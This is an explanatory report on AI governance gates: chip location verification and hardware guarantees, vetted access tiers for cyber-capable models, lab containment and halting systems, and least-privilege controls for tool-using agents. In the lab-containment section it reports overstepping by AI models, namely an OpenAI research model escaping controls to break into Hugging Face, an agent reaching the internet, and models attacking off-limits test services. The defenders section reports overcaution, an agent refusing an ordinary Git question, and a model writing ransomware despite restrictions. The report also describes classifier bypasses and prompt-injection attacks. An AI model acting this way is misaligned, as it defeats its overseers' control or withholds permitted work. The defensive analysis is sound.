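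Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a flexHEG device, though flexible, can separate good uses from bad ones only where the computation itself differs. Searching software for weaknesses involves the same computation whether the person doing it plans to repair them or exploit them. The device would therefore have done little to resolve the dispute over Fable 5, which was about what users might do with the vulnerabilities the model found.

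The designers also can't easily promise that nobody will misuse the open rules. Petrie and colleagues considered restricting in advance what later rules could demand, such as banning any that force a chip to report its location. They thought this would be very difficult, because it would require a bottom layer of firmware that is correct from the start, since nobody could update it, and a definition of a forbidden rule exact enough for a machine to apply. Their most promising way to rule out forced controls is to leave out forced updates, so that the device can prove what its owner did but cannot impose new restrictions.

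Even if each enclosure wrongly detected tampering only once in a hundred years, a cluster of 10,000 would have about two false alarms a week, and the owner could lose an expensive chip each time. The guarantee processor might also slow the AI chip, since it would handle all the chip's traffic, but Ansari found no published figure for the slowdown.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) compares four ways to add such guarantees. Building them into new chips gives the best security but takes longest. Engineers could also fit a guarantee processor to existing machines, for example by replacing the card that connects a chip to the network. Firmware and ordinary software can be deployed faster still, but they rely on whatever protection the hardware already has.

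For the built-in version, Petrie and Aarne estimate that chip designers would need one to four years to change all leading designs, and that the new chips would need another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace the old ones in frontier AI development. The whole transition would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from when a manufacturer begins serious work. If that work began in December 2026, the transition would end between August 2030 and late 2034. Petrie and Aarne had hoped for deployment at scale by 2027, because developers may still be using the data centres of the late 2020s when much more dangerous systems arrive. Only the quicker and weaker versions could come close to 2027.

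### How many chips go missing

The most immediate use for a gate on a chip is to enforce export controls, because the United States bars sales of the most advanced AI chips to China and smugglers bring them in anyway. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* includes one estimate that they brought in more than 450,000 in 2024 and 2025. That is enough for one or two of the leading AI supercomputers of early 2026.

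The true figure could be very different. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), told Tavenner that prosecutors and journalists have uncovered more than ten smuggling schemes, which set a minimum. Researchers at Epoch AI and CNAS have built statistical models to estimate the rest, but the answer depends on the share of smuggling that remains hidden. If half is hidden, the total is twice what investigators have found, and if 90% is hidden, it is ten times as much.

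Part of the difficulty is that a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and any of them can divert it. In *Covert Compute*, Kondi (2026) used Chinese government records, trade data and company records to trace routes that included purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified to the US Senate on 3 December 2026 that he probably learned around 2025 that smugglers might be taking Nvidia chips to China. Senators repeatedly asked him how many chips had gone to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company at the centre of the diversion allegations, but he did not tell them, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

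### What a ping can prove

Location verification could show that a chip has left the location its buyer declared. In the ping-based version, a server at a known location sends the chip a random challenge. The chip signs the challenge with its private key and returns it, and the server measures how long the exchange took. The signature shows which chip answered, and the delay sets an upper limit on how far the chip can be from the server.

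No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300,000 km a second. The signal has to go out and come back, so the chip's distance is at most the speed of light times the delay, divided by two. If a server in Singapore receives the answer after 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 300,000 × 0.010 / 2 = 1,500 km away. The chip cannot be in Shenzhen, in southern China, because Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore and an answer from there would take at least 17 milliseconds.

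The 1,500 km is an upper limit, and the chip is usually much closer, because light travels about a third slower in optical fibre than in a vacuum, cables do not run straight, and the chip needs time to compute its signature. Each extra millisecond of delay raises the limit by 150 km, so a slow answer leaves open whether the chip has moved. With several servers in different places, a regulator can draw a circle around each one and look for the chip where the circles overlap.

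*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), put the precision of such methods at roughly 10 to 1,000 km. CSET's more recent figure is about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is precise enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not Singapore from Johor Bahru, the Malaysian city just across the water.

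GPS is far more precise but less suitable. Its signals are too weak to get through a data centre's walls, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, and IAPS found that an adversary could fake them with equipment costing about $200.

A ping detects that a chip has moved, but a smuggled chip that fails the check still works as well as before, and someone still has to find it. Disabling it would take another mechanism, such as a region lock that shuts off a chip in the wrong country or a regulator's refusal to issue its next licence. The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress that would require companies to verify the location of exported AI chips, explicitly does not require a kill switch, according to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*.

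A chip's location also doesn't show who is using it. If a Chinese company rents computing power from a data centre in Malaysia, the chips will pass every ping. The US government addressed this in November 2026 with a separate rule against renting China large quantities of chips that China may not buy.

### Comparing pings with inspections

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026, is the most thorough comparison of ways to find diverted chips. Feldgoise and two colleagues judged each method by whether its results are verifiable, accurate, secure against manipulation and repeatable. They considered five categories:

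- physical inspections, in which an official visits the data centre
- mail-in inspections
- video inspections
- inventory management tools
- geolocation, which includes GPS, estimates based on the networks a chip connects to, and pings

Only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria. The other methods were not secure enough, and some also fell short on accuracy or verifiability.

To compare pings with physical inspections, the CSET team simulated more than 10 million scenarios and calculated how many diverted chips each method would find per dollar. Pings found at least as many as inspections in every scenario. Their advantage grows as companies deploy more chips, since a server can check another thousand chips far more cheaply than an inspector can.

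Inspectors are still needed. A ping gives investigators a lead, and CSET recommends following it up with physical inspections. Extra leads would be of limited use if the US Commerce Department lacked the staff to do that. CSET expects the cost of evading the check to deter some smugglers, but Feldgoise thinks the size of that effect can't be known.

IAPS estimated in 2024 that a software-based system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years, and Ansari cites a network of several dozen servers. CSET is less optimistic, calling the cost "feasible but non-trivial". It also warns that location verification has significant shortcomings that reduce its value, and it thinks the policy debate has neglected them. It still concludes that the checks would strengthen enforcement.

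CSET recommends letting companies choose their own method at first, so that the government can see what works before requiring one. It wants a single body to track where each chip should be, even after several resales, because a ping is useful only if someone can compare the result with the chip's expected location. An independent company would run the servers, so that chip manufacturers would not check their own customers.

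The industry has already moved some way towards this. Nvidia has a monitoring tool called Fleet Intelligence and plans to require location verification from cloud companies outside the United States, although Voltgrid News reports that Nvidia has given no start date. In March 2026 an industry association that Nvidia belongs to called mandatory tracking "potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026) says that Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the Chip Security Act, recalls Nvidia's staff telling him privately that the company could track its chips. Nvidia's later plans make his account easier to believe.

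The check can be trusted only if the key that identifies the chip is secure, and an adversary might be able to extract it. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose recognizing a chip by small physical differences in its hardware instead. In small-scale tests, their method re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy. It would need much larger tests before a regulator could rely on it to tell apart hundreds of thousands of chips of the same model.

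### Which mechanisms exist today

Ansari's taxonomy sorts 20 mechanisms for governing AI hardware by how close they are to use. Several appear at more than one level, because a simple version exists but a stronger one does not. The table gives examples from each level.

| Readiness | Examples |
|---|---|
| Deployable now | Cloud companies' usage records, monitoring of power consumption, physical inspections, export controls |
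| Near term | Software-based location checks, a registry of chips, attestation with existing commercial hardware |
| Needs research and development | Tamper-resistant meters, proof of how a developer trained a model, flexHEG, embedded off-switches, licences enforced by hardware |
| Speculative | Training runs that start only when several parties sign, limits inside the chip on how many chips can work together |

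Most mechanisms ready today rely on a company or person the regulator can compel. A government can order a domestic cloud company to hand over records or close an account, and a court can punish the company if it lies. Under a treaty between rival states, neither side has that power over the other. Each would have to trust evidence from chips that the other owns, guards and perhaps manufactures, so the hardware would need to withstand tampering by a state with expert engineers and a strong reason to cheat.

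The mechanisms most useful for a treaty, such as tamper-resistant meters and off-switches, are the least mature because commercial customers have never needed that kind of protection. Physical inspection is the main exception, since inspectors can already visit data centres and Ansari rates it a strong fit for a treaty. But inspections take a lot of labour, and inspectors cannot see what happens between visits.

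The ratings are one researcher's reading of published work, and companies or intelligence agencies may have got further in secret. But Ansari reported in April 2026 that nobody had built flexHEG or the embedded off-switch, let alone tested either against physical attack.

An owner with enough time, money and skill may be able to defeat any gate on a chip in their physical possession. Ansari therefore argues for a standard like that of nuclear inspectors, who aim to make cheating expensive and likely to leave traces. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips, which makes this standard more realistic, because an attack that needs delicate work on each chip is hard to repeat that many times.

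Time may be the tighter constraint. Ansari expects the most important mechanisms to take six to eight years or more to develop and spread, and thinks governments can require them only while a few companies make nearly all advanced chips. Ansari estimates that this period will end in about 2032 in the pessimistic case and about 2036 in the optimistic one. If work began at the end of 2026, the mechanisms would arrive between late 2032 and late 2034, which is too late in the pessimistic case but in time in the optimistic one.

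Those dates combine separate trends, not all of which threaten every gate. More advanced chipmaking in China would put more chips beyond the reach of a US rule, as Huawei's already are. Ansari also counts the spread of training methods that link distant data centres over ordinary internet connections. O'Gara and colleagues expect these methods to weaken limits on cluster size, but to affect licences and location checks less, which apply to each chip separately.

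## How do companies stage access to a model's most dangerous skills?

A company that runs a model on its own servers can enforce a gate more easily than a chip manufacturer can, because it handles every request and can change the rules for one customer without affecting the others. A developer gives up that control if it publishes a model for anyone to download.

### From staged release to structured access

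In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write plausible news stories. OpenAI worried that people would use the model for disinformation and spam, so it published only a small version at first, then released larger versions in stages. In November, having found no strong evidence of misuse, it published the full model.

Staging gave OpenAI nine months to look for problems, but the company could not take back versions people had already downloaded. In *Structured Access* (2022), the AI governance researcher Toby Shevlane described an alternative in which the developer keeps the model and lets people use it through an interface. The developer can then limit what each person does and prevent anyone from copying or altering the model. OpenAI had begun offering GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, this way in 2020.

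### One request, three answers

Developers now also offer nearly the same model with different restrictions for different users. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) includes a demonstration in which a user asked for a program that exploits a published software flaw. Defenders write such programs to check that a repair has worked. The ordinary version of GPT-5.5 refused and offered safer help, such as a scanner for affected versions of the software.

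For a user approved under Trusted Access for Cyber, OpenAI's vetting scheme, the same model wrote the exploit and a vulnerable server to test it on. When the user asked to run the exploit against a live target, the approved version refused too. Only GPT-5.5-Cyber, a variant for a smaller group of customers who go through stronger checks, complied.

The wording of a request for help attacking a target doesn't show whether the sender has permission. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the simpler example of "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could serve a defender or an attacker. The company therefore collects evidence about the sender.

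Companies loosen the blocks in different ways. Anthropic puts different safeguards around the same underlying model, as with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber to refuse less often than GPT-5.5, without trying to make it much more capable. The later GPT-6 Cyber, released on 5 November 2026, is also more skilled, and OpenAI reports that it outperforms the general-purpose GPT-6 Astra on most cyber tasks (Shao, 2026, *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*).

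### Blocking classifiers and the safety margin

Classifiers do most of the blocking, and they check both users' requests and the model's answers. Anthropic had already used such classifiers in its 2025 ASL-3 safeguards against biological and chemical weapons.

Because classifiers make mistakes, Anthropic sets them to block some harmless requests in order to miss fewer dangerous ones. They block clearly dangerous requests, such as one for a chain of exploits, and ambiguous ones, such as a request to find vulnerabilities. As a safety margin, they also block requests that are probably harmless. For Fable 5, Anthropic made this margin much larger than at any earlier launch, knowing that the extra refusals would frustrate users.

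A wide margin can block many harmless requests. Suppose that 100 of a million requests are harmful, and that a classifier catches 99 of them but also flags 1% of the harmless ones, blocking 9,999. If the company widens the margin until the classifier catches all 100 but flags 5% of the harmless ones, it blocks 49,995. Stopping one more harmful request means blocking about 40,000 more harmless ones. That may be worth it if the request would have led to a serious attack. But the wrongly blocked requests come mostly from security staff, because their ordinary work looks the most like an attack.

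A wide margin brings the classifier closer to the fail-safe default that Saltzer and Schroeder recommended, because a request has to look clearly safe to get through. It also makes some bypasses less useful, since a user who tricks the classifier in a minor way may get answers only to the harmless requests in the margin. Anthropic distinguishes these minor bypasses from narrow harmful ones, which unlock one dangerous behaviour, and universal ones, which unlock a whole class of them.

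Anthropic considered all the bypasses of Fable 5 reported by 30 June to be minor, including the one that led to the June suspension. In response to that bypass, it trained a classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. When Fable 5 blocks a request, the user gets a notice and the request goes to an older model, Opus 4.8.

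Anthropic's safeguards were still imprecise in October. According to *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the company's publicly available models "block most cyber work". Defenders who need more access have to apply for it.

### Anthropic's three tiers

The Cyber Verification Program reduces the blocks for security professionals Anthropic has vetted. Since 6 October 2026, it has had three tiers, all of which include Mythos models. The table is based on Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

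| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work it unlocks | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, confirming vulnerabilities | Penetration testing, simulating attackers, developing exploits | Testing critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
| Who may apply | Organizations and individuals | Organizations | Organizations |
| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
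| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

Penetration testers and red teams attack a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses before criminals do. Even a power company applying for Specialized Access must show that it has authority to test the relevant systems and explain what it can't do with Red Team Access. Anthropic reviews these applications with the US government.

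The user limits are part of the gate. On Anthropic's developer platform, every administrator counts towards the limit, and if an organization exceeds it, all of its workspaces lose the special access until the organization is back within the limit. Anthropic also advises customers to follow the principle of least privilege by giving the upper tiers only to staff who need them.

The rules on API keys guard against theft. An API key works like a password that a program sends with each request, so anyone who copies it can use the account. Defense Access currently accepts only keys that expire within seven days, and from 15 December 2026 it will accept no API keys. Applicants for the upper tiers must confirm that they replace their keys at least every seven days, but the platform's setup rules require them to turn keys off. Anthropic recommends that programs use workload identity federation,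 in which a program proves its identity to receive a short-lived credential.

Members must normally let Anthropic retain their data so it can look for misuse, though some exempt organizations can use the program internally without retention. No tier permits mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (flooding a service with traffic until it fails), physical damage, extortion, election interference or any request with a stated malicious purpose. The program leaves the safeguards for other fields in place, so a bank's red team, for example, gets no extra help with biology.

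### A small testing firm applies

Suppose a penetration-testing firm with six employees wants Red Team Access. An administrator applies through the firm's developer platform account or Enterprise plan, because the cheaper Team plan qualifies only for Defense Access. The administrator gives the firm's legal name, address and registration number, and shows a government photo ID.

The firm then has to confirm that it runs background checks, controls the devices its staff use, restricts outgoing network traffic, and has staff log in with company accounts and a method that resists phishing. A large company probably has most of these security measures already, but a six-person firm may need to do a lot of work to meet them.

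Next comes proof that the firm does this work for a living. A testing firm can use one strong credential, such as an industry accreditation or a recent credit for a flaw in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. If this firm has no such credential, it must instead supply all of the following:

- a business registration at least one year old
- public information about its testing services
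- at least two testers with certifications in offensive security
- a redacted contract or test report, or a client reference, from the past 12 months

A new firm or a tester who works alone could not qualify this way. If a firm applying for Red Team Access already qualifies for Defense Access, Anthropic grants Defense Access while it considers the rest of the application. If Anthropic refuses Red Team Access, the firm can apply again after seven days.

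Approval initially covers only work on the firm's own systems and independent research, so client work needs a separate application. The simplest option is a managed service, in which the firm's staff use the model and clients receive only finished work that the staff have reviewed. Anthropic aims to decide on such services in about a week. If the firm waits for Red Team Access before applying, the two reviews would take about three weeks in total under the published targets, but Anthropic warns that Red Team reviews are running late.

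### How OpenAI checks its users

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot on 5 February 2026, alongside the model GPT-5.3-Codex. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, individual applicants show a government ID through Persona, which Anthropic also uses. OpenAI also considers other signals, such as the condition of the applicant's device.

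A verified account is worth stealing, so OpenAI also tightened its login rules. Since 1 September 2026, individual members have had to log in with a hardware-backed passkey, a private key stored in a physical device such as a small USB stick. A thief who learns a member's password still can't log in without that device. Members who don't comply can still use ChatGPT, but only with the standard level of model access. Organizations can instead confirm that their own login systems resist phishing.

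Passkeys make automated work harder. Forrester's *OpenAI Makes Hardware Passkeys Mandatory For Its Highest-End Cyber Model* warns that customers cannot fully automate the use of API keys with the service. This is a practical problem because much security work consists of scans that run unattended overnight.

OpenAI now groups its trusted access under the name Daybreak, although the sign-up form linked from *GPT‑6 Cyber* still uses the name Trusted Access for Cyber. Daybreak Blue is for defensive tasks, and Daybreak Red is for simulated attacks and similar work. This division resembles Anthropic's two lower tiers. Google's Fairwind Program gives vetted defenders access to its Gemini 4 Argon model without the usual cyber restrictions.

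OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber first to selected Daybreak Red customers. By default, their API requests must come from networks that OpenAI has approved (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*), so a stolen credential is of little use on a thief's own network.

None of these checks shows whether a verified tester has permission to attack a particular system. OpenAI tries to reduce that problem by training GPT-6 Cyber to attack only the targets a researcher has authorized. To test this, OpenAI gives the model a hard assignment in an environment where nearby services are easy to compromise but off limits. Without special safety instructions, the model attacked an off-limits service in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6-Cyber. With the instructions, GPT-6 Cyber didn't attack any off-limits services.

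These results come from OpenAI's own test and measure how the model behaves on its own. They do not show that anything would stop the model if it exceeded its authorization. The model also relies on the researcher to say honestly which targets are authorized.

### Complaints from defenders

Security professionals complain that the gates block ordinary work and also let dangerous work through. Helton (2026), who does red-team work, describes running into both problems within days in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*. When Helton asked Anthropic's coding agent about configuration options in Git, a tool programmers use to track changes, the agent refused because the request had triggered its restrictions on cyber content.

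Helton applied to the Cyber Verification Program and was approved a few days later. The approval still excluded writing ransomware, but the model wrote some anyway. Helton concluded that the vetting "wasn't exactly robust" and that the remaining ban was closer to a suggestion than a security control. This was one person's experience in April, before Anthropic rebuilt the program. Under the October rules, anyone who wants to do offensive work must provide much more proof, but that does not make the classifiers better at blocking what is still prohibited.

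The companies concede that they block too much. When OpenAI launched its scheme, it acknowledged that restrictions had long caused friction for people acting in good faith. Anthropic warns that its safeguards may block allowed work, even for approved members, while it refines them.

Another complaint, made by O'Shei (2026) in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, is that vetting by corporate account protects companies that can afford expensive contracts. Those companies' products depend on open-source software, whose maintainers often have no security budget and may face attackers with similar tools before they can use the best ones themselves.

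Individual maintainers can apply for Anthropic's Defense Access, and OpenAI is opening Daybreak Blue to more individual researchers. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced $35 million in credits for organizations that help secure open-source projects. But a maintainer working alone still can't get Anthropic's Red Team Access, and credits don't give volunteers more time to review the results.

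### From 50 organizations to about 200

Anthropic first gave outsiders access to a Mythos model through Project Glasswing, which it launched on 7 April 2026. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), roughly 50 partners began scanning their own code with Claude Mythos Preview. By early June they had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity.

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organizations from more than 15 countries to its restricted cybersecurity program, bringing the total to roughly 200 (Tolomia, 2026, *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners*). The new members included power, water, healthcare and hardware companies. Anthropic chose organizations where an attack could be catastrophic, and estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people.

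Even 200 is far fewer than the hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers that Anthropic expected to need the most advanced cyber abilities. It also expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. The gate was therefore a way to give defenders a head start, and each month spent vetting them shortened that head start.

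Anthropic wrote in the same announcement that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards good enough to release such abilities to everyone. A week later it released Fable 5 to the public. The release was consistent with that statement because Fable 5 blocked these abilities for both defenders and attackers, without solving the problem of telling them apart, and made the model's other skills available.

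In August Anthropic found a way to give more people the benefits of Mythos 5 without letting them control it. Customers of its Claude Security product can have the model scan code they own, and they receive a list of flaws with suggested patches. They can't ask it for an exploit, because the product never passes their prompts to the model. This limits what customers can do, so Anthropic needs to know less about who they are.

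On 6 October Anthropic merged Glasswing into the Cyber Verification Program. Existing members moved to Specialized Access without reapplying, according to 정 (2026), in *앤트로픽, AI 보안검증 확대⋯전력망·금융망까지*. By Anthropic's count, Glasswing had found more than 129,000 vulnerabilities between April and July, 33,000 of which it classed as high-risk. Anthropic had said in June that the bottleneck was now checking, reporting and patching vulnerabilities, which broader access does little to speed up.

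### Stages inside the laboratory

A model can do damage before any customer has access to it. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, an OpenAI research model got past the controls meant to keep it off the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Customer vetting would not have helped, because the user was OpenAI itself.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out pre-release gates. A model moves from research to staff use, and then to outside customers. OpenAI reviews the model and its safeguards before each move, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

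During research, OpenAI uses safeguards that don't depend on the model behaving well. It trains frontier models without an internet connection, inside several layers of isolation, and has its strongest models try to break out to find weaknesses. It also monitors everything these models produce.

Letting staff use the model is a large step because the model can then reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. Before allowing this, OpenAI tests whether the model tries to get around restrictions and whether monitors can follow its reasoning. It also adds the classifiers that public users will face. Before a public release, it runs further safety tests, and for the most capable models it brings in outside testers.

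OpenAI can also stop a model that is already running. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that connects to every job in which a research model produces output, and halts that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The system enforces the halt on the servers that run the model, so it works even if the researcher who wrote the job included no way to stop it. As another fail-safe default, frontier models also stop if Control Room itself fails.

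The servers check whether each job has permission to continue, but they store the result for a short time to avoid checking constantly. This causes the 35-second delay, which OpenAI is trying to remove. The delay matters more when many agents work at once. OpenAI has used 10,000 together on a single mathematical problem, and in 35 seconds they would do about 97 hours of combined work.

People usually take much longer than 35 seconds to decide. On 20 September an OpenAI agent in training got limited internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later, but the job stopped only after two and a half hours. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated and added further blocks.

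One remedy is to make stopping the default. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes, and that a run stops if staff cannot clear the alert in that time. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors. Few companies would devote that much computing power to a gate unless they thought the danger was already present.

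### Which gates came first

Companies built most of these gates after the capability existed but before the public could use it. Anthropic, for example, already had Mythos Preview when it set up Glasswing.

| Gate | When it began | What already existed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's rule for the most dangerous models | April 2025 | No OpenAI model that had reached its top cyber level |
| Trusted Access for Cyber | February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex, but not the stronger GPT-5.5 or GPT-6 |
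| Project Glasswing | April 2026 | Mythos Preview, which the public could not use |
| Fable 5's larger safety margin | June 2026 | Mythos Preview, in use by Glasswing partners |
| OpenAI's hardware passkeys | September 2026 | Trusted access, for seven months |
| OpenAI's rebuilt research isolation | After July 2026 | A model that had broken out |

Trusted Access for Cyber shows the advantage of starting early. When GPT-6 Cyber arrived nine months later, OpenAI already had a way to verify users and a group of verified customers. It still added stricter conditions, but it did not have to design an access scheme while holding back a finished model.

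The only gate that clearly came before the capability was a written rule. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not release a model that reaches the "High" level of a dangerous capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. If a model reaches "Critical", the next level up, OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced on 1 September 2026 that Astra was the first model to reach Critical for cybersecurity. Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

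The rule was ready before the mechanism. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, reported that the company was still strengthening the security of its research environments, and cited the July break-in and early evidence about Astra. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* added that developers should have to document the safety of a frontier training run before continuing it. Full safety cases, the evidence-based arguments used in aviation and nuclear power, remained an aim.

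The threshold for requiring safeguards during development may also have been too high. The research model that broke out in July was about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI had rated the cyber version of GPT-5.6 only High. If the research model belonged at the same level, the requirement did not yet apply to it.

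## How is an agent's use of tools authorized?

A gate at a model's API controls what the model will help with. An agent also acts, often in systems the model's developer does not run, such as a customer's email account or a company's database. Those systems have their own gates, but engineers designed most of them for people or for programs that do the same few things every time.

### What happens when an agent calls a tool

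A language model only produces text, so it needs other software, called the host, to act for it. The host gives the model a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the arguments it takes, which are the details of a call, such as an email's recipient and text. To use a tool, the model writes a structured request that names the tool and fills in the arguments. The host runs the call and returns the result, and the model then writes its next request or its final answer. One user request may set off 5 to 20 calls, according to *ToolMinimize* (2026).

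Most tools also need a credential, typically a token, which is a string of characters that works like an API key. In *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026) distinguish two sources of credentials. Either the user delegates their own access, or an organization gives the agent its own identity. In both cases, whoever issues the credential fixes the agent's authority at that point, before the agent has chosen any actions.

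In practice, an agent that works for a user often gets all of the user's permissions. The developer of an ordinary program knows which permissions it will need and can request only those. A general-purpose agent may summarize a document and later repair software, so a credential that covers all its tasks is too broad for any one of them. Surapani and colleagues add that agents are useful because they are flexible, which tempts developers to give them many tools and credentials at the start. The tool standard MCP had no authorization rules for its first four months and did little to discourage this.

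Accounts and programs had excess authority long before agents existed. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa cite one vendor's analysis in which cloud accounts used only 1% of their permissions, and a study of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows in which 99.8% had more authority than they needed. Most of this excess authority does no harm because nobody uses it. An agent is more likely to use it because the agent chooses its own actions, and the text it reads can influence those choices.

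### The confused deputy

In 1988 the programmer Norm Hardy described a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. The compiler had permission to write in a directory that also held the system's billing records. Users could choose a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one user chose the billing file. That user didn't have permission to change the file, but the compiler did, so the compiler overwrote the records.

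Hardy called this the confused deputy problem. A confused deputy is a program that holds authority for one purpose and uses it on behalf of someone who lacks it, because the program cannot match each request with the right permission.

Surapani and colleagues give an example in which a user asks an agent to summarize the invoices in an inbox, and one of the emails contains text requesting a payment. The agent passes the request to a second agent that handles finance, but does not tell it that the user asked only for reading. The finance agent has a valid credential, so the payment goes through. The payment service has identified its caller correctly, but nothing in the call shows that the request came from a stranger's email.

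Indirect prompt injection means planting instructions in material that an agent will read. It is harder to prevent than the compiler's mistake, which came through one well-defined input where a programmer could add a check. An agent receives instructions and data as the same kind of text, and it may follow a planted instruction in one run and ignore it in the next. Training and warnings make agents less likely to follow planted instructions, but Surapani and colleagues argue that neither can replace enforcement outside the model.

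A more thorough solution is to give programs no general authority. Under this approach, called object capabilities, the user would have given the compiler access to one specific output file, and could not have given it access to the billing file without already having that access. Surapani and colleagues found no agent framework that applies the approach end to end.

### Five levels of narrowing

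Suppose a developer connects a coding assistant to GitHub, a service where programmers store code in repositories and discuss bugs in posts called issues. The developer uses an older type of token with a scope called "repo", which covers every repository the developer can access. According to Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, this gives the assistant about 40 tools, 16 of which can write. The developer then asks for a summary of the open issues in one public repository, a task that requires two read-only tools.

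Surapani and colleagues list five levels at which a system can apply least privilege. For this task, they would work as follows:

1. **Visible tools.** The host shows the agent the two reading tools and leaves out the rest, including all 16 that can write.
2. **The current step.** The agent first lists the issues and then reads them. Once it has read them all, it needs no tools to write the summary, so the gate withdraws both.
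3. **Arguments.** Both tools take the repository's name as an argument. A rule fixes that name, so the agent cannot use them on the developer's private repositories.
4. **Returned data.** The summary needs the text of the issues but not, for example, any email addresses in them. The gate removes these before the model receives the result.
5. **Sub-agents.** If there are 300 issues, the agent may divide them among three sub-agents. Each gets permission to read its own 100 issues, and none gets the developer's token.

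Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa cite a reported attack of this kind, in which a planted instruction in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish what it found. Removing the agent's tools for writing to repositories would have prevented the publication, and a rule restricting the arguments it could pass to its tools would have prevented the reading. A newer type of GitHub token, limited to reading one repository, would have prevented both.

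At the second level, *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) proposes hiding each risky tool until the task requires it and a trusted source has confirmed the authorization. An email agent would have no sending tool until someone had confirmed the recipient. In a controlled benchmark, planted instructions could not trigger the hidden tools. The protection failed when planted text could forge the confirmation, and it does not prevent bad arguments from being passed to a visible tool.

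*ToolMinimize* intercepts each tool call before it runs and reduces the personal data in its arguments, using notes in the tool's description about what the tool needs.

For sub-agents, Surapani and colleagues point to macaroons, a type of credential that a holder can add restrictions to. An agent can use one to make a weaker credential for a sub-agent, such as one that expires sooner or gives access to fewer files. Versions designed for agents are still early proposals.

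The developer may next ask the agent to fix a failing build, which requires writing code, and then to work in a different repository. GitHub can already issue tokens that expire after an hour and cover only named repositories and permissions. The hard part is choosing new limits for each task without making the developer do it by hand.

### How Progent checks each call

In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a language model chooses the limits and an ordinary program enforces them. Progent sits between an agent and its tools. Each rule allows or forbids a tool and can set conditions on its arguments. In the GitHub example, a rule would allow the issue-reading tool only when the repository's name matched the one in the request.

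Progent checks each tool call against the rules that forbid calls before the rules that allow them, and it blocks any call that no rule covers. The check doesn't use a language model, so the same call under the same rules always gets the same result.

A language model does draft the rules from the user's request, and it proposes changes as the agent learns more. Planted text could influence those changes, so Progent compares the old and new rules before applying them. If A(P) is the set of all calls that the current rules P allow, then new rules P′ take effect automatically only if

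A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

Progent checks whether the new rules allow any call that the old rules did not. It does this with an SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values can satisfy a set of logical conditions. If the solver finds such a call, the change widens the agent's authority and needs approval.

In Shi and colleagues' main example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The first rules allow only a search for that email. Completing the list requires summarizing recent emails and posting the summary to the user's account on the chat service Slack, so Progent proposes adding tools to read email and post messages. This change needs approval because it widens the rules. After the agent looks up the user's Slack name, Progent restricts posting to that name, a change that needs no approval. One of the emails contains a planted instruction to forward the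 inbox to an outsider. No rule allows sending email, so Progent blocks the call, and the agent finishes the summary.

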